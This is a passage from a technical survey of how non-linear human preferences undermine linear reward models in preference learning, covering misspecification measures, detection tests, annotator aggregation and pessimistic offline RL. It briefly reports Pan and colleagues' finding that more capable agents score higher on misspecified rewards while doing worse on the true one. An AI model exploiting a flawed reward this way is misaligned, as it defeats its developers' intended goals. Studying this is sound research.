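If ρ is 0.5, the true shortfall is at most twice the shortfall under f, Δ_f. A learner that reduces Δ_f to zero therefore also reduces the true shortfall to zero. We cannot guarantee this if we know only ε.

*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proves this for two algorithms, but only when ρ is very small. The first repeatedly eliminates actions that look bad, and its guarantee requires ρ to be at most 1/(16√d), which is about 0.001 with 4,096 features. The second is LinUCB, a standard algorithm that picks the action with the highest plausible reward. Its limit on ρ also falls slowly as the number of rounds T grows. The paper defends the condition by noting that 1/√(log T) is still 0.19 after a trillion rounds, but this leaves out a factor of 8d in the denominator. With 100 features, and with features, weights and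 noise all of size 1, the limit is about 0.0003.

In the three-answer example, no linear function meets the condition. The function would have to be exact at B, the best answer. Its slope would have to be positive to keep the error at A below A's shortfall, but negative to do the same at C. The best compromise is a slope of zero, which gives ρ = 1. This value correctly indicates that no linear reward ranks B first.

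A small ρ doesn't protect developers who train on a fixed set of comparisons, however. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 0.01, 0 and 0.50. A line with a slope of 0.52 that is exact at C has a ρ of about 0.06. But if annotators compare only A and B, they will slightly prefer A, so the learned slope will be −0.1 and the policy will pick A, which earns 0.49 less reward than C would. The algorithms that Liu, Qiao and colleagues study would avoid this because they choose which actions to try and observe numerical rewards.

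### Errors on the training comparisons

All the measures so far require the true reward of every response. Developers can learn more easily about the responses that annotators compared. Under Bradley-Terry, the true difference in reward for a pair is the log-odds of people's choices, so in principle enough repeated judgements of the pair reveal it. This leads to the average squared error under the data,

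min over θ of E_D[(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂) − θ·Δφ)²].

Liu, Qiao and colleagues report that Krishnamurthy and colleagues use a measure of this kind for numerical rewards in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (2021). The square root of the measure is 0.042 when annotators compare the three answers equally often and zero when they compare only A and B.

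To get from this average to the loss, we need to know how common the relevant pairs are in the data. Draw one response from the best policy and one from the trained policy. If each such pair is at most κ times as likely as in the training comparisons, and the trained policy maximises the learned reward, then

SubOpt(π̂) ≤ √κ × (root-mean-square error of the learned differences on the training pairs).

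With all three pairs equally common, the best policy gives B and the trained one gives A. The A–B pair makes up a third of the data, so κ is 3 and the loss is at most 0.07. The actual loss is 0.01. If the data contains only A–B comparisons, the relevant pair, B–C, never occurs. No finite κ exists, so an average error of zero does not bound the loss.

Developers train reward models by minimising log-loss, so a related measure is the excess log-loss of the best linear model. This is its average log-loss minus the average log-loss of someone who knows the true choice probabilities:

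E_D[KL(p* ‖ σ(θ̄·Δφ))].

Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL divergence to differences in probability, implies that the average squared error in the predicted probabilities is at most half the excess log-loss. An excess of 0.0002 therefore means a root-mean-square error of at most one percentage point.

A model's rewards can be far off even when its predicted probabilities are nearly right. If the true difference in reward is 10 and the model predicts 5, both imply that people almost always pick the better response. The excess log-loss for that pair is only 0.006, about the same as for a model that predicts 0 when the true difference is 0.23. A reward model can therefore badly understate how harmful a response is while barely increasing its log-loss, if annotators only compare that response with much better ones.

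Errors measured on the trained policy's own responses, the kind that online DPO collects, can be as poor a measure of loss as errors on the training data. After training on A–B comparisons with a uniform reference policy, a policy with τ = 0.1 gives C 56% of the time, and the root-mean-square error on pairs of its own responses is 0.40. With τ = 0.01, the policy is worse because it gives C almost always, yet the error falls to 0.01. Nearly every pair now consists of two copies of C, and the reward model correctly predicts no difference between identical answers. Detecting the loss requires comparing the policy's answer with a better one that the policy no longer gives.

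### Distances between the learned and the true reward

The measures based on the best linear reward describe a function that the developer may never learn. An alternative is to compare the true reward with the reward model that training actually produced. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* gives a bound of this type. If the policy class can express the best policy for every reward in the reward class, the loss in penalised reward from two-stage training is at most

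max over y, y′ of [(r*(y) − r*(y′)) − (r̂(y) − r̂(y′))].

One measure is the largest error in any reward difference, which remains valid whatever data the developer used. It is 0.57 with A–B comparisons and 0.06 with all three pairs. The bound avoids the error in Nika and colleagues' theorem because it uses the learned reward r̂ instead of the best linear one. It is also pessimistic, since the pair with the largest error may be two responses that no sensible policy would give.

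Two reward functions can be far apart numerically and still rank policies the same way, for example when one is double the other. If a reward r is small, it is numerically close to its opposite −r, but the two rank policies in reverse order. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores some of the differences that don't affect the ranking. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that ignores all of them.

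Computing a STARC distance between two reward functions takes three steps. The first removes the parts of each function that cannot affect how policies rank. In tasks with many steps, these include potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. When the task is to give one response to one prompt, this step only needs to subtract the average reward of the possible responses. The second step divides each result by its size so that scale no longer matters. The third measures the distance between the two standardised functions. With the ordinary Euclidean distance, the result ranges from 0, for rewards that rank all policies in the same order, to 2, for rewards that are exact opposites.

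For the three answers, the distance between the true and learned rewards is about 2.00 with A–B comparisons and 0.11 with all three pairs. EPIC with uniform weights gives half of each value here.

Skalse and colleagues prove that such a distance bounds the loss from above and below. For a single prompt, the upper bound takes only a few lines. Let u and v be the standardised true and learned rewards, let S be the size by which we divided the true one, and let δ be the difference between the response probabilities of two policies π₁ and π₂. If the learned reward rates π₂ at least as high as π₁, then δ·v ≤ 0. Switching from π₁ to π₂ therefore costs

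S(δ·u) ≤ S δ·(u − v) ≤ √2 · S · ‖u − v‖.

With all three pairs, S is 0.39 and the distance is 0.11, so the loss is at most 0.06. The lower bound means that for some pair of policies, the loss is at least a fixed multiple of the distance. Any other distance with both an upper and a lower bound of this kind must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

EPIC lacks this guarantee. Its bound multiplies the distance by the size of the reward function, which in tasks with many steps can be arbitrarily large compared with the difference between the best and worst policies. Skalse and colleagues compared the measures on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC, 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance and 0.87 for the version that uses absolute values instead of squares.

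For language models, these distances have several drawbacks. Computing them requires the true reward. They also depend on every possible response, so developers would have to estimate them from samples, and sampling noise can inflate the result. In a simulated task called Reacher, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.90 between two rewards whose true distance is zero, although the estimates ranked four alternative rewards in the expected order. The upper bound also covers all pairs of policies, including ones that training would never produce.

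Both distances ignore the scale of the reward, but scale affects the policy when training includes a KL penalty. Multiplying a learned reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing τ by 10, so two reward models at a distance of zero can produce quite different policies.

### Errors in the model of human choice

A learner can also go wrong by misunderstanding how people choose. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study a learner that infers a reward from demonstrations. The reward has true parameters θ*, but the learner's model of the demonstrator is wrong. In each state s, the person acts according to π_H(·|s; θ) and the learner assumes π_M(·|s; θ). They define two measures of the mismatch:

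- worst-case divergence: the maximum over θ and s of KL(π_H(·|s; θ) ‖ π_M(·|s; θ))
- weighted divergence: the average of KL(π_H(·|s; θ*) ‖ π_M(·|s; θ*)) over the states that the person visits.

Hong and colleagues' negative result uses the worst-case divergence and applies when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any dataset and any ε > 0, they construct a demonstrator whose worst-case divergence is below ε and whose most likely actions are exactly those in the dataset. But the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the squared distance between the two most distant allowed parameter values. They describe the error as arbitrarily large, which is true if the parameters are unbounded. If the parameters' length is capped at 1, the theorem gives an error above 1.41, out of a possible 2.

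The construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the actions in the dataset. With continuous actions, a very narrow spike in probability density hardly affects the divergence, but it can completely change which parameters best explain the data. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. The construction also doesn't carry over directly to pairwise comparisons, because a distribution over only two outcomes can't have such a spike.

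Their positive result assumes that the log-probability of every action, under both the person's behaviour and the learner's model, is strongly concave in the parameters. Roughly, if raising a parameter makes an action less likely, raising it further never makes the action more likely again. With c as the minimum curvature, the average squared error in the parameters is at most

(2/c) × weighted divergence.

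A better model of people then guarantees a tighter bound on the error. In simulated grid worlds and a lunar landing game, including tests with human data, small divergences did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

The constant 2/c can be large, though. Suppose the true reward in the three-answer example were −0.5φ, and annotators picked B over A 50.25% of the time, when Bradley-Terry implies 48.75%. The divergence is only 0.00045, but the curvature for this pair is 0.25 × 0.1², or 0.0025, so 2/c is 800 and the bound on the squared error is 0.36. The learned slope is +0.1 instead of −0.5, so the actual squared error is 0.6², which is also 0.36. Even a small error in the choice model can therefore reverse the learned preference when annotators compare responses with similar features.

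In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate look for necessary and sufficient conditions for a learner to tolerate a given error in its model of behaviour, which separates harmless errors from harmful ones. They turned to the degree of misspecification in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

### The measures on one example

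The table applies these measures to the three answers, assuming unlimited data and a policy that picks the answer with the highest learned reward. The last column shows where we would need to know people's true rewards, or at least the differences between them.

| Measure | Only A–B compared | All three pairs compared equally | Where true rewards are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error ε | 0.0285 | 0.0285 | All answers |
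| Gap-adjusted error ρ | 1 | 1 | All answers |
| Root-mean-square error on compared pairs | 0 | 0.042 | Compared pairs |
| Excess log-loss | 0 | 0.0002 | Compared pairs |
| Root-mean-square error on the policy's own responses | 0 | 0 | Policy's responses |
| Error in the choice model | 0 | 0 | All answers |
| Largest error in a learned reward difference | 0.57 | 0.06 | All answers |
| STARC distance (maximum 2) | 2.00 | 0.11 | All answers |
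| **Actual loss** | **0.48** | **0.01** | Best and chosen answers |

Both measures on the compared pairs are zero for the data that lead to the largest possible loss and positive for the data that lead to almost none. The comparisons with C that prevent the failure also make the linear model fit worse, so a developer who chose the dataset with the better fit would choose the one that leads to the failure.

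The same can happen with other kinds of reward error. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the learned reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the probability that people would find a response acceptable and s is a spurious component. Training favours responses that score well on either q or s. In the paper's simplest example, the reward appears predictive in training, but RLHF lowers the true rate of acceptable responses.

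## Can misspecification be detected, and how much has been found?

Developers can detect misspecification if the linear reward mispredicts comparisons they have collected. If annotators compare only A and B, the linear reward predicts their choices exactly, so no test based on those comparisons alone can detect the misspecification. When the linear reward does mispredict some of the collected comparisons, tests differ greatly in which errors they can detect and how many comparisons they need. Studies of real preferences have found that reward models' predictions often differ from people's preferences, but these studies rarely show whether non-linearity is the reason.

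### Comparing with a richer model

The most direct test is to fit a linear reward and a more flexible one to the same comparisons and compare their log-losses on held-out comparisons. If the flexible model has learned the true choice probabilities, its log-loss should be lower by the linear model's excess log-loss.

In the three-answer example, this excess is only about 0.0002 when annotators compare all pairs equally often. The difference between the two models' log-losses has a standard deviation of about 0.02 across comparisons, so a developer would need about 37,000 held-out comparisons before the expected difference was twice its standard error. In the accuracy and detail table, which is much further from linear, the excess is 0.055 when annotators compare all six pairs equally often, and about 140 held-out comparisons are enough.

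If the flexible model outperforms the linear one, the developer still has to rule out other explanations. The linear model may have been trained badly, or people may follow a distorted choice rule that makes a linear reward look non-linear. Worse performance by the flexible model is only weak evidence that the reward is linear, because the model may have had too little data.

### White's information-matrix test

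White's test doesn't need a second model. If the linear model is correct, the matrices V and H in the sandwich formula are equal, so a developer can estimate both and check whether they differ by more than chance. For one comparison, (Z − p)² − p(1 − p) simplifies to (Z − p)(1 − 2p). Averaging over comparisons gives

V − H = E_D[(p* − p)(1 − 2p)ΔφΔφᵀ],

where p* is the true choice probability and p is the best-fit model's prediction.

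The factor 1 − 2p is zero when the model predicts an even split, so the test doesn't detect errors on those pairs. In the accuracy and detail table, the best-fit model predicts an even split between a brief and a detailed response of equal accuracy, but people prefer one of them 73% of the time. These are the model's largest errors, and they contribute nothing to V − H. The test can still reject the model, but only because of smaller errors on other pairs.

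Errors can also cancel. When all pairs of the three answers are equally common, A–C and B–C contribute nearly equal amounts with opposite signs. White's test would therefore need several million comparisons to detect the difference, compared with 37,000 for the held-out test. For a language model with 4,096 features, each matrix also has about 8.4 million distinct entries, so a developer would have to choose a few to test.

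### Refitting on other comparisons

If the reward is linear, the best-fit weights are the same whichever responses annotators compare. A developer can therefore collect a second set of comparisons, using responses sampled differently, then refit the model and check whether the weights change by more than expected from their standard errors.

This test can detect the failure in the three-answer example. Suppose the developer has a million A–B comparisons, which give a slope of about +0.1. The model predicts that people will pick C over A 52.5% of the time, but they actually pick it 38.5% of the time. About 50 comparisons of A with C are enough to show the discrepancy. If the developer instead split the A–B comparisons into two random halves, the weights from the two halves would agree, and the developer would not detect the failure.

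So the test takes little work if the developer knows which responses to add. The trained policy's responses are an obvious choice, provided annotators compare them with responses the policy has stopped giving. After training on A–B comparisons, the policy picks C, so a developer following this rule would test the right pair.

Weights can also change for reasons unrelated to the features. If the second group of annotators is less careful, for example, all the weights may shrink by a similar proportion. Changes in the ratios between weights, or in their signs, are better evidence of non-linearity. Using the same annotators and prompts for both sets also helps.

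### Testing the choice model

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, test whether comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, with each of n items given its own score. They measure how far the true choice probabilities are from the closest Bradley-Terry model, roughly as a root-mean-square difference over pairs. When annotators compare every pair k times, the smallest departure their test can reliably detect is of order 1/√(nk), and they prove that no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

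With n = 100 items and k = 10 comparisons of each pair, 1/√(nk) is about 0.03. Ignoring constants, the test can detect a typical departure of three percentage points with about 50,000 comparisons. It becomes more sensitive as the number of items grows, even if k stays fixed. Makur and Singh also show that a departure of order 1/√n can be enough to make Bradley-Terry scores order the items differently from Borda counts, which rank items by their average win rate.

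This test gives each item a free score, so it doesn't use features. The annotators in the three-answer example follow Bradley-Terry exactly, so their choices would pass however badly a linear reward fitted them. The test would reject cyclic choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which no reward function can explain.

For language models, each prompt needs its own set of scores, and many preference datasets contain only two responses per prompt. Bradley-Terry can fit any choice probability for a single pair, so such data cannot test it. With three or more responses per prompt and repeated comparisons, a developer can separate the two kinds of error. The choice model causes the increase in log-loss from unrestricted choice probabilities to free scores, and the features cause any further increase from free scores to a linear reward.

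### When people seem irrational

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, treat apparently irrational behaviour as a sign that the learner's features are incomplete. They study a robot arm that learns how a person wants it to carry a cup. The robot gives each path x a cost θ·Φ(x), where Φ lists features such as the cup's distance from the table and the weights θ have length 1. It assumes that the person demonstrates a path with probability proportional to

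exp(−β θ·Φ(x)).

The person chooses paths at random if β is zero, and almost always chooses a low-cost path if β is large. Many methods fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer β and θ together. If the person cares about something that the robot has no feature for, the demonstrations will look haphazard under every θ, so the inferred β will be low. The robot can then ask for clarification or ignore the demonstrations.

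In a test of this method, 12 people guided the arm from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficient motion, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the correct weights with a high β from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept it away from their bodies, for which the robot had no feature, β was low for all weights.

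The method failed when the person started from a different position. Some paths that avoided the person's body now avoided the laptop too, and the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. A missing feature can therefore go undetected if it is correlated with a known one in the data. The method could also suggest that a feature was missing when it wasn't. The ideal path for staying close to the table drops to it immediately, but people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration could look noisy even though the robot's model included the relevant feature. Combining all 12 demonstrations corrected this error.

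Bobu and colleagues use a faster estimate of β when a person pushes the arm while it is moving. The robot compares the actual push with the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than necessary, they were probably trying to change something else. The less likely it is that the robot's features explain the push, the more the robot scales down its usual update to the weights.

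In a user study, 12 participants corrected the robot in four tasks. The robot had a feature for what they were correcting in two of the tasks and lacked it in the other two. Regret, measured here as the difference in features between the desired path and the actual one, was significantly lower with the new method when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), but not when it was present (p = 0.999). Participants also reported less unintended learning (p = 0.005), but their ratings of how well the robot completed the task and understood them did not differ significantly. The robot avoided drawing wrong conclusions from corrections about the missing preference, but it never learned the preference itself.

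The same idea applies to pairwise comparisons. If the weight vector θ is scaled to length 1, the choice probability becomes σ(β θ·Δφ), where β is the length of the unscaled vector. In the earlier example, where answers P and Q have a reward of 1 and M has a reward of 0, people prefer P to M 73% of the time, but the best-fit slope is zero, so they seem to choose at random. The low β correctly indicates that the model is missing a feature.

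But a low β can also mean that people are careless or really are indifferent. Repeated judgements of the same pair help distinguish these cases. If people choose P over M 73% of the time and the model predicts 50%, they are responding to something that the features don't capture.

A high β does not guarantee safety either. With only A–B comparisons, the slope is 0.1, which might look suspiciously low. If people preferred B to A by 0.1 instead of 0.01, the slope would be 1, and the policy would still pick C. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a learner without the right feature may still explain a person's input fairly well, and that this is more likely when the set of possible rewards is more expressive. Language models are especially exposed to this problem because they have thousands of features.

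### When the errors are on rare prompts

All of these tests need data from the prompts on which the linear reward is wrong. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, tries to quantify how many comparisons a learner needs when those prompts are rare. He considers two possible worlds whose rewards differ only on a small set of hard prompts. Three numbers describe the problem:

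- The prevalence α is the share of prompts that are hard.
- The bias b is how far people's choice probability on a hard prompt is from one half.
- The separation γ is the true reward, averaged over all prompts, that a policy loses if it is optimal for the wrong world.

Prompts arrive at random, and the learner decides whether to ask for a comparison on each. On the other prompts, people choose at random. Gaikwad's theorem gives a lower bound on the suboptimality gap after n prompts. In at least one of the two worlds, the expected gap of any learner is at least

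(γ/4) · exp(−nα · 4b · artanh(2b)).

For small b, the exponent is about −8nαb². The proof bounds the KL divergence between the data that the two worlds produce. Only comparisons on hard prompts contribute to it, and on average there are at most nα of these. If the divergence is small, no method can reliably tell which world produced the data.

Suppose 1% of prompts are hard and b is 0.1, so people's choices on them split 60 to 40. The lower bound on the gap is 0.11γ after 1,000 prompts and less than 0.0001γ after 10,000. The gap is an average loss over all prompts, and rewards in the paper lie between 0 and 1, so γ is at most 0.01 in this example. A rare error therefore matters in this framework only if even a small average loss is serious, as it might be when the hard prompts are requests for dangerous help.

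Gaikwad then supposes that an oracle tells the learner which prompts are hard. If the learner asks for comparisons only on those and takes a majority vote, he argues, the gap falls to η after about

(1/(2αb²)) · log(γ/η)

prompts. To reduce the loss to 1% of γ in the example, the learner would have to see about 23,000 prompts but ask for only about 230 comparisons. The oracle saves annotators' time, but hard prompts still arrive just as rarely.

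The paper models people's choices incorrectly. Suppose a hard prompt has two responses, y₁ and y₂, and y₁ is better in the first world while y₂ is better in the second. People favour the better response with probability 1/2 + b in the first world and 1/2 − b in the second, so they pick y₁ with probability 1/2 + b in both. Because the comparisons look identical, neither more data nor the oracle can help, and any learner loses at least γ/2 in one of the two worlds.

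Both bounds still hold if we instead assume that people favour the better response with probability 1/2 + b in each world, so that their choices are noisy but not systematically wrong. The theorem therefore shows how much data a learner needs to detect anything that affects only rare prompts, whether or not the feedback is biased.

That version does apply to non-linear rewards. Suppose the reward is linear in one world, while in the other people's preferences depart from that linear reward on a rare set of prompts. The same calculation then limits every test of linearity that uses randomly sampled prompts. If the set makes up 0.1% of prompts, and the probability that people choose a given response on those prompts is 60% in one world and 40% in the other, the exponent doesn't reach −1 until the learner has seen about 12,000 prompts.

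Instead of sampling prompts at random, developers can write prompts that are likely to cause trouble and collect more comparisons on those. Gaikwad suggests finding hard prompts by looking for large prediction errors in an audit set, or for disagreement between two reward models. If a detector finds only half of the hard prompts, the learner needs about twice as many prompts. But either kind of detector could miss C in the three-answer example if the audit set contained only A–B comparisons and both reward models were linear. Gaikwad describes experiments to test these ideas but gives no results.

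### Do trained features predict better than fixed ones?

Researchers introduced the errors by hand in early experiments on reward misspecification. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine misspecified rewards in four simulated environments, including traffic control and a pandemic response. More capable agents often scored higher on the misspecified reward and lower on the true one, sometimes after an abrupt change in behaviour. Some of the misspecified rewards put the wrong weights on the right quantities, while others used a different quantity, such as average speed instead of commuting time. The experiments show that misspecification can do harm, but they don't measure how far rewards learned from people's comparisons are from linear.

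A better way to study that question is to train two reward models from the same pretrained network on the same comparisons, training only a linear head on fixed features in the first and the whole network in the second. If the second has a clearly lower held-out log-loss, people's rewards are probably not linear in the original features. Lambert (2025) notes in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers usually attach a linear head to a language model, and less commonly fit a linear layer directly to its final embeddings.

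One recent comparison seems to favour the linear reward. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses a linear reward model in a method for generating private training data. On Anthropic-HH, a dataset of people's choices between assistant responses, the linear model picked the preferred response 66% of the time, compared with 62% for a fully fine-tuned GPT-2. The researchers conclude that the linear model captures preferences effectively.

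A linear model outperforming a fully trained network doesn't show that the reward is linear. A fully trained network can represent every reward that a linear head on the same network can, so if both models started from the same network, the fully trained one must have performed worse because of overfitting or poor optimisation. If the linear model used features from a stronger network, the result mainly shows that those features were better.

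The choice of network can easily make a difference of four points. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) gives the accuracy of fully fine-tuned reward models on two public datasets, rm-static and SHP:

| Base network | Accuracy on rm-static | Accuracy on SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 60.5% | 60.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.8% | 64.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4% | 66.5% |

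Accuracy rises by 7.9 points on one dataset and 5.7 on the other as the network grows. A penalty that encourages sparse weights adds about one more point on each.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of misspecification, because it depends only on which response gets the higher reward. If annotators compare the three answers equally often, the true reward predicts 57.9% of their choices and the best linear reward predicts 57.7%. The linear reward puts A and B in the wrong order, but people choose between them almost at random, so the mistake barely affects accuracy. Greatly understating how bad C is would not change accuracy either, as long as C still ranked last.

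Higher accuracy does not always lead to better outputs either. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) studies linear heads on the fixed features of models that process images and text. These heads made strong reward models, but the signals they picked up depended on the training comparisons and on the layer that supplied the features. The researchers also used the reward models for best-of-N selection, in which a model generates N responses and the reward model picks one. Retraining on verified examples of the model's own outputs improved the selection of image captions but lowered benchmark accuracy. They recommend testing a reward model on how well it selects among the outputs of the policy it will be used with.

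### What do reward models disagree with people about?

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, examine which qualities a reward model rewards and how often it disagrees with people. They use 160,800 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset and two versions of an open-source reward model, one from before training on these comparisons and one from after. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each response for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness and eloquence. The researchers then regressed the reward on these labels, with a separate constant for each pair:

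reward = constant for the pair + Σ (coefficient × label) + error.

Training raised the coefficient on harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and the one on helpfulness from 0.79 to 1.08, and lowered the one on eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. This suggests that the model learned to reward the qualities that the dataset was meant to teach. Yet in 26% of pairs, it still gave the higher reward to the response that people had rejected. In 8% of pairs, the model had agreed with people before training but disagreed afterwards.

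Even a perfect reward model could produce a disagreement rate of 26%, so the rate alone does not show misspecification. Under Bradley-Terry, people sometimes choose the response with the lower reward. If the true rewards differed by 1.05 in every pair, they would do so 26% of the time. To show that the reward model was wrong, the researchers would need to know how consistently people judge the same pair.

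Their other results suggest that noisy choices are at least part of the explanation. GPT-4 Turbo's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness favoured neither response in 73% of pairs. When the labels favoured one, they matched people's choices in 86% of the pairs that the reward model got right both before and after training, but in only 34% of those it got wrong both times. Revel and colleagues suggest that the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo reflect the same interpretation of the two qualities, which sometimes differs from the annotators'. The researchers also read the paired responses and found many hard to tell apart.

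The regression can't test whether the qualities combine additively, because it has no term for a combination such as accurate and detailed. It would therefore miss the interaction in the earlier table. It also describes the learned reward, which may be additive even when people's preferences are not.

Surprisingly, the reward after training is 0.38 lower for coherent responses and 0.17 lower for honest ones, holding the other labels fixed. Omitted interactions could cause this, but so could overlapping or unreliable labels. When the researchers relabelled 1% of the data with other language models, the labels for eloquence and sentiment were in some cases uncorrelated with GPT-4 Turbo's. A more informative study would use labels from people, add products of the labels to the regression, and check whether they improve predictions of people's choices on new pairs.

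### What averaging over people does to linearity

Even if each person's reward is linear, the combined choices of many people may not look linear. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, model person h's reward as

r_h(x, y) = w_h·φ(x, y),

where everyone shares the features φ but has their own weights w_h. The average of these rewards is also linear, with the average weights. But comparisons from many people reveal the average of their choice probabilities, and σ is curved, so this differs from the choice probability under the average reward.

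Suppose half the population gives a single feature a weight of 3 and the other half gives it a weight of −1, so the average weight is 1. The table shows how often a randomly chosen person picks the response with the higher feature value, and the reward difference we would infer using Bradley-Terry.

| Difference in feature | Choose the higher value | Inferred reward difference | Average reward difference |
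|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 61.1% | 0.45 | 1 |
| 2 | 55.8% | 0.23 | 2 |

No single reward function can explain these choices. For responses with feature values of 0, 1 and 2, the comparisons of 0 with 1 and 1 with 2 imply reward differences that add up to 0.90, but the direct comparison of 0 with 2 implies a difference of only 0.23. With enough comparisons, a test of the Bradley-Terry model would reject it, and a developer might attribute the failure to the features even though each person's reward is linear in them.

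Disagreement between people can give the learned weight the opposite sign from the average weight. If 30% of people have a weight of 5 and 70% have a weight of −1, the average is 0.8. But when two options differ by 1 on the feature, only 48.6% choose the one with the higher value, so the learned weight is negative. Each choice counts equally however strongly the person feels, so a large group with mild preferences can outvote a smaller group with strong ones.

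If the data record who made each choice, developers can check for this by fitting separate weights for each person. Barreto and colleagues do so with a neural network that learns φ from all annotators together. To adapt to a new person, they hold φ fixed and fit only that person's weights, by logistic regression on a small number of comparisons.

Their approach assumes little about any one person, since φ can be a complicated function of the text. If there are as many features as annotators, each feature could be one annotator's reward. The assumption becomes testable when a few features have to predict the choices of people who weren't in the training data.

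Barreto and colleagues ran most of their tests on simulated people. They defined 13 measurable features of responses, such as length and number of adverbs, and each simulated person either liked or disliked each feature. Their network never saw these features, but with 10 comparisons from each new person, it predicted about 70% of that person's choices. A standard reward model whose final layer was refitted to the same 10 comparisons did no better than an unadapted one. The researchers conclude that features trained on pooled choices don't capture how people differ. Because the simulated people had linear preferences by design, the experiment shows that the network can recover such preferences but doesn't test whether real people have them.

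A more realistic test used existing reward models as the annotators, eight on one dataset and ten on another. The researchers removed pairs on which the models largely agreed, trained on all but one model, and predicted the left-out model's choices after seeing 50 of its comparisons. In most cases, their method matched or beat both the standard reward model and the version with a refitted final layer. Each annotator model had learned from the pooled choices of many people, so the test shows how well a linear combination predicts other reward models, but not how well it would predict an individual person.

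## Can the guarantees be repaired?

Theorists can restore a guarantee when preferences are not linear, but every repair requires something extra, such as a reward class that contains the true reward, a known limit on the error ε, a known reference policy, or comparisons that include the responses the policy might choose. Several of these repairs would stop the policy in the three-answer example from picking C, the worst answer.

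### A richer reward class

If linear rewards can't express people's preferences, developers can use a class that can. Zhu and colleagues extend their analysis to rewards that depend on the weights in a curved way, as they do when developers train a whole network. They assume that the rewards are at most α₀ in size, their gradients with respect to the weights at most α₁, and their second derivatives at most α₂. The squared error in the learned weights, measured in the directions that the data cover, is then at most of order

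d/(γ²n) + (α₂/γ + α₁α₂B)B².

Here B is the maximum length of the weight vector, and γ is the smallest slope of σ over the possible reward differences. The second term vanishes for a linear reward, because α₂ is zero, but remains for a non-linear reward however large n is. Zhu and colleagues leave open how to remove it.

The leftover term doesn't prove that learning fails. Zhu and colleagues also show that the true weights minimise the expected loss, although other weights may minimise it too. For instance, swapping two hidden units of a neural network changes the weights but not the rewards, so we can't identify a unique set of weights however much data we have.

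Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this difficulty by bounding the error in the rewards instead of the weights. Their algorithm works with any class of bounded reward functions and has three steps:

1. Find the reward function in the class with the highest log-likelihood.
2. Keep every reward function whose log-likelihood is within a margin ζ of that maximum.
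3. Choose the policy whose advantage over a reference policy is largest under the least favourable reward function in the set.

The last step uses the advantage over a reference policy because comparisons only provide information about differences in reward. Theorists call the overall approach pessimism, and Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for linear rewards already uses a version of it. A pessimistic policy avoids responses that the data barely cover, because some reward function in the set will give them a low reward.

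Zhan and colleagues prove that the policy falls short of any target policy by at most order

C_r · κ · √(log M / n).

M measures the size of the class as roughly the number of functions needed to approximate every choice model in it to within 1/n. κ is the inverse of the smallest slope of σ, and C_r measures how well the comparisons cover the target policy.

The number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to log M. For linear rewards, log M is about d times a logarithm, which matches Zhu and colleagues' result. Adding all squares and pairwise products to 4,096 features gives about 8.4 million features, so the number of comparisons needed grows about 2,000-fold. For a network, log M typically grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, so the theorem would require billions of comparisons to train a reward model the size of InstructGPT's. Networks often learn from far fewer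 comparisons, which this bound doesn't explain.

The required number of comparisons also depends on the range of rewards. If the range widens from 1 to 5, κ rises from 5 to 150 and the required number grows about 870-fold.

A richer class of reward functions also requires better data coverage. With linear rewards, the data only have to cover the feature directions that the target policy uses. If the class contains every function, the data have to include the target policy's responses, or whole sequences of actions in tasks with many steps. If the target policy is twice as likely to take the right action at each of 10 steps as the policy that generated the data, it is 1,024 times as likely to produce the full sequence. Zhan and colleagues prove that good coverage of the individual steps is not enough in general.

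In the three-answer example, adding φ² as a second feature makes the true reward realizable, since 0.163φ − 0.633φ² reproduces every difference in reward. If annotators compare only A and B, many pairs of weights fit their choices perfectly, and some of these rate C above the other answers while others rate it far below. Maximum likelihood can't distinguish between these pairs. Under pessimism, the low ratings count against C, so the policy picks B, the best answer. The gap is zero even though annotators never compared C with anything.

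This result requires the true reward to lie inside the larger class, which Zhan and colleagues assume. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also fits a general reward class by maximum likelihood. If the true reward lies outside the class the developer chooses, an approximation error returns, and the usual form of pessimism can make matters worse.

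### How wide should the pessimistic set be?

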